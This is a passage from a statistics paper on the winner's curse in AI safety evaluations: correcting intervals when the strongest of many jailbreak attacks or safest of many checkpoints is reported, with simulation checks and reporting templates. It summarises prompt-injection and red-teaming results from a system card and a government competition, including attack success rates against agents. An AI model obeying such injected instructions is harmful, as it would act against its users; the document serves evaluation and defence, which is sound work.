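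*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a few private variants at a time, for example three. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, providers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. Arena labels such models' ratings as preliminary, which addresses the winner's curse but doesn't show how many variants lost.

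### Attacks that nobody tried

Unlike a hidden candidate, an attack that nobody tried has no score, and no calculation on the existing results can give a useful upper limit on its success rate. Two models could respond identically to all 50 attacks in a sweep, while a 51st attack always works against the first model and never works against the second. The sweep's results follow the same distribution for both models, so any upper limit computed from them does too. To be valid for the first model, the limit must be 100% in at least 95% of repetitions, and it is then 100% just as often for the second. Testing more requests per attack doesn't change this.

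An assumption about how the team chose its attacks can replace some of the missing information. Suppose it drew the 50 attacks at random from a large, defined pool, and the best one scored 60%. With 97.5% confidence, at most 7.1% of the pool is stronger than the strongest attack drawn, because 0.929^50 is 0.025. Also with 97.5% confidence, that attack's true success rate is at most 64.9%. Together, these two bounds give 95% confidence that at most 7.1% of the pool succeeds more than 64.9% of the time.

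That is still a weak safety claim. In a pool of 10,000 attacks, 7.1% is 710 attacks, and a real attacker would look for the strongest of them or invent one outside the pool. Red teams also usually pick attacks they expect to work rather than drawing them at random. This probably makes the sweep more informative, but nobody can calculate by how much.

### What locally simultaneous inference needs from the list

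Locally simultaneous inference needs a full list of candidates because its screening margin has to cover every one of them. Zrnic and Fithian's proof also requires the list to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

When the candidates have recorded scores, a long list widens the interval only slightly until the margin, which grows with the list, is large enough to include them. In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the margin exceeds 50 points beyond about 8,700 attacks, and the correction then counts all the hopeless attacks again.

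A candidate without a score can't be screened out. Suppose the red team has scores for its 50 attacks but may have lost the records of up to 450 others. Screening removes the 45 weak attacks and leaves five, but the 450 without scores still have to be counted. The interval is ± 9.7 points, the same as with a Bonferroni correction for all 500.

Leaving out candidates makes the interval too narrow. Suppose a team tests 500 equally good checkpoints with independent errors and forgets 450 of the losers. Locally simultaneous inference on the remaining 50 gives an interval of ± 8.2 points, which contains the winner's true score only about 78% of the time.

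An adaptive search is the extreme case. The search above, whose only feedback was whether each candidate beat the best so far, scored 50 of 560 trillion possible candidates, so screening could remove at most 49.

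## Choosing a method, checking it and reporting the result

Most correction methods need something an evaluator may not have, such as the losing candidates' scores or new test items, so the evaluator can usually choose a method by answering a few practical questions. They should do this, and fix the target and the selection rule, before seeing any scores. If they compute several 95% intervals and publish the narrowest, its coverage is no longer guaranteed to be at least 95%.

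### A decision procedure

1. Can the team afford fresh items? If so, it should set them aside before the search, test the winner on them and report the ordinary interval. This works for any kind of search and supports conditional claims, so the other questions no longer matter. The number of new items depends on the claim. For the CROWDED winner, it would take more than about 600 to expect a better one-sided lower limit than the Bonferroni correction gives.
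2. Is the list of candidates complete? If earlier scores shaped later candidates, the team needs the fresh items after all, unless the search received very little feedback. If the list was fixed but nobody knows its exact length, a Bonferroni correction with a generous ceiling works.
3. Did the team keep all the scores? If not, Bonferroni is again the default. A log showing that the lost candidates scored below some low figure can be enough for locally simultaneous inference.
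4. Can the team estimate the candidates' correlations? This takes item-by-item results, a few hundred independent items and rates that aren't close to 0 or 100%. The maximal-z method, screening on differences and the hybrid interval then become available. Otherwise, the team should use Bonferroni corrections throughout, with exact binomial limits for rare failures.
5. Will the scores be spread out or crowded? Locally simultaneous inference and the zoom correction help if many candidates trail far behind. If the field is crowded, they give roughly the Bonferroni interval.
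6. Does the claim concern one named candidate, whichever others might have won? Such a claim needs conditional coverage. Without fresh items, the team can split its existing items or select the winner by weighted lottery. A polyhedral interval is also valid if its assumptions hold, but a close runner-up can make it useless.

The evaluator has to answer the fifth question before seeing the scores, which is awkward, though a previous sweep may help. Wrongly guessing in favour of locally simultaneous inference does little harm.

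Making the search's test large enough to avoid a correction takes many items. By Xu and colleagues' rule, keeping the winner's average inflation below ε takes about (δ/ε)² items, where δ/√N is the average inflation on a test of N items. For 50 equally good candidates with rates near 50% and independent errors, δ is about 1.12, so keeping the inflation below one percentage point takes about 12,700 items per candidate.

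### The two example sweeps side by side

The table collects the 95% intervals for the two winners, both of which scored 60% on 400 items. It assumes independent errors.

| Method | SPREAD-OUT | CROWDED | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 55.1% to 64.9% | 55.1% to 64.9% | A candidate chosen before the scores |
| Bonferroni | 51.8% to 68.2% | 51.8% to 68.2% | A ceiling on the number of candidates |
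| Bonferroni lower end, ordinary upper end | 51.8% to 64.9% | 51.8% to 64.9% | The same, plus equal standard errors |
| Locally simultaneous | 53.5% to 66.5% | 51.8% to 68.2% | The full list and its scores |
| Locally simultaneous lower end, ordinary upper end | 53.5% to 64.9% | 51.7% to 64.9% | The same, plus equal standard errors |
| Zoom correction | 53.6% to 66.4% | 51.8% to 68.2% | The full list and its scores |
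| Hybrid | 50.6% to 64.9% | 50.3% to 64.5% | Normal errors and their correlations |
| Polyhedral | 48.0% to 64.8% | 36.7% to 64.4% | Normal errors and their correlations |
| Retest on 400 new items | New score ± 4.9 | New score ± 4.9 | New items |

Only the last two methods have conditional coverage.

The one-sided 95% lower limits are 54.1% (SPREAD-OUT) and 52.2% (CROWDED) with locally simultaneous inference, and 52.3% for both with Bonferroni.

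### Checking coverage by simulation

A method's guarantee may fail if the test items are related, the rates are extreme or the test is short. An evaluator can check for such failures by simulating sweeps with known true scores.

A simple model is enough to start with. It gives each candidate j an ability θ and each item i a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of a pass to

1/(1 + exp(−(θ_j − δ_i))).

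The check then goes as follows:

1. Fit the model to the table of item-by-item results.
2. Choose an ability for each simulated candidate. Its true score is its average pass probability over the whole distribution of difficulties.
3. Draw 400 new difficulties and simulate a pass or fail for every candidate on every item.
4. Pick the winner by the rule used in the real sweep, and compute its interval with the same code.
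5. Record whether the interval contains the winner's true score and, if it doesn't, on which side it misses.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 2,000 times.

Xu and colleagues used a model of this kind to test their bias correction, but they didn't measure the coverage of intervals. The model fitted to SWE-bench Verified had item difficulties with a standard deviation of 2.65, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the results of two candidates that each pass about half the items. Their 100 simulated benchmarks would be too few to estimate coverage. If the true coverage is 95%, an estimate from 100 simulated sweeps has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points from 2,000.

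The fit also excluded 28 of the 500 tasks, on which every model had the same result. On a safety test, the model may refuse a large share of the requests whatever the attack. Leaving those requests out of the simulation makes its scores too high, so the evaluator has to add them back as items on which every attack fails.

The choice of abilities in step 2 matters most. The observed scores are more spread out than the true ones because they include noise, so a simulation that treats them as true understates the effect of selection. For the CROWDED sweep with evenly spaced rivals, such a simulation would give the ordinary interval about 66% coverage. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as the shrinkage estimate suggests, coverage is about 47%. If all the checkpoints are equally good, it is 28%. An evaluator should run all three versions and judge the method by the worst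 result.

A method fails if its coverage is below 95% by more than simulation error can explain, which for 2,000 sweeps means below about 94%. If nearly all the failed intervals lie above the true score, the method hasn't removed enough of the winner's curse. For an interval with 2.5% allotted to each end, misses above and misses below the true score should each stay within 2.5%, even if the total is below 5%. Running the ordinary interval through the same code is a useful check. If it appears to cover 95% of the time among 50 equally good candidates, the code probably has an error.

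For a conditional claim, the evaluator has to estimate coverage separately for each winner. A candidate that wins 1% of sweeps wins only about 20 out of 2,000, so a useful estimate of its coverage could take 50,000 sweeps.

Three departures from the simple model deserve their own runs:

- Clustered items. Suppose the 400 requests form 40 groups of ten, and a candidate's errors on two requests in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. The true standard error is then √(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 1.38 times what the usual formula gives. With 50 equally good candidates and independent errors between them, a Bonferroni interval that ignores the groups covers the winner only about 65% of the time. To reproduce this, the simulation needs group effects that differ between candidates, because a group that is equally hard for everyone doesn't change who wins.
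- Unequal variances. The simulation should use each candidate's actual number of items, because a candidate tested on fewer items is more likely to win by luck.
- Near ties. The evaluator should vary both the number of candidates near the top and the gaps between them, since a method can work for exact ties and for clear leaders but fail in between.

The simple model also assumes that the same items are hard for all candidates. Different kinds of jailbreak may work on different requests, which lowers the correlation between their scores and increases the winner's curse. To see whether this matters, one can compare the correlations in the simulated tables with those in the real one.

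If several methods pass the check, the evaluator can compare them by *interval score*, as Arawjo does. This score combines width and coverage in one number, and lower is better. For a 95% interval, the standard formula takes the interval's width and, if the interval misses the true value, adds 40 times the distance by which it misses. The evaluator should make this comparison on an earlier sweep or name a fallback in advance, such as Bonferroni with exact limits. Otherwise they could use the check to pick the most flattering interval.

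### What developers and governments disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, gives detailed counts for prompt injection. These attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and tested them in 37 scenarios. The estimated chance that an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. Anthropic reports this benchmark only for models that Gray Swan's competitions hadn't targeted, so Fable 5.1's own results shouldn't have influenced which attacks were selected and thereby inflated these rates.

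A second test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario and one layer of safeguards turned off, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The results table gives no intervals. It marks the best score in each column, with a note that this ignores the margin of error. Treating the 8,000 attempts as independent would give the 9.26% rate a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a claim about coding scenarios in general. If the 40 scenarios were a random sample, an exact 95% interval for the share with at least one success would run from about 62% to 89%.

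Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic does give margins of error. On 300 harmful election-related requests, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.67% of the time, ± 0.66 points. Several other models scored 100% with no margin, probably because the normal approximation gives a zero-width interval when there are no failures. If a model answered each of the 300 requests once with no failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.0%.

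Most of the card's results come from the final snapshot of the model. When Anthropic describes its evaluations, it mentions other snapshots from various points in training but not how many there were. The number would matter if Anthropic had chosen the final snapshot because of its scores on the same tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models into one capability scale, using the same kind of ability-and-difficulty model as the simulation above. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, with 95% confidence intervals. The table of nine individual benchmarks gives percentages without intervals.

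CAISI also states that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which addresses a different selection problem, the choice of which benchmarks to report. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as leading models released two months earlier. On CAISI's evaluations, it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. Selective reporting could explain this gap, but so could differences in what the benchmarks measure.

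Some claims need no interval. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes over 250,000 attack attempts by more than 400 participants against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. The winner's curse doesn't affect that result because it only records what happened, and readers can see from the number of attempts how hard people searched. A success rate for the best attack would need a correction or a retest.

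Intervals are often missing in other areas too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined studies of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 sets of reported results had no measure of variability.

### What a reader needs to recompute the headline

Existing reporting standards cover part of what a reader needs. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the number of items, the exact model versions, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases. A maximum over several runs is a selected score, so a reader also needs to know how the evaluator selected it.

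One of their invented examples shows how selection can go unnoticed. Evaluators try out prompts and tools on a subset of the test items and refine them over several rounds. If those items also count towards the final score, they bias the chosen setup's score upwards. The evaluators should leave those items out of the final score, or count every setup they tried as a candidate.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a machine-readable format for results, has fields for the standard error and the bounds of a confidence interval. The confidence level is optional, although an interval means little without it. For the winner of a sweep, the entry should also include the number of candidates and the selection rule.

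The table shows a complete entry for each example sweep. The corrected scores come from the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which is also the basis of the RULER report format.

| Item | SPREAD-OUT | CROWDED |
|---|---|---|
| Target | True success rate of the winning attack, with one attempt per request | True safe-response rate of the winning checkpoint, with one answer per request |
| Candidates | 50 attacks, listed in advance | 50 checkpoints, listed in advance |
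| Selection rule | Highest success rate | Highest safe-response rate |
| Per-item table | 400 requests × 50 attacks | 400 requests × 50 checkpoints |
| Raw score | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected score | 57.6% | 55.4% |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 64.9% | 51.8% to 64.9% |
| Method | Locally simultaneous lower end, ordinary upper end | Bonferroni lower end, ordinary upper end |

The target for an attack success rate should include every part that Chouldechova and colleagues list, from the success criterion to the rule for combining attempts, as well as the exact system under test. In Anthropic's test with the automated attacker, a safety filter could pass requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% therefore measures the whole system and provides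 little information about Fable 5.1 alone.

The candidate count, or a stated ceiling on it, should cover everything that could have supplied the headline, including abandoned runs.

The per-item table should mark which items belong together. A reader can use it to recompute the standard errors and correlations, repeat the selection and try another correction. It has only 20,000 cells for either example sweep, and a team can replace the harmful requests and the attacks with code numbers before publishing it. If even that is too sensitive, the team can follow McCaslin and colleagues' suggestion to give sensitive details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. The team should also publish any random seeds and the size of the screening allowance, which is 0.25% for the SPREAD-OUT interval in the table.

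A headline sentence for the SPREAD-OUT sweep could read:

> The strongest of the 50 attacks we tried obtained harmful answers to 60% of 400 requests, with one attempt per request. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, corrected for choosing the best of 50, is 53.5% to 64.9%. Attacks we did not try may be stronger.

For the CROWDED sweep:

> The checkpoint we selected from 50 responded safely to 60% of 400 harmful requests. After correcting for selection, we estimate its true rate at 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.8% to 64.9%. We cannot conclude from these results that it is safer than the other 49.
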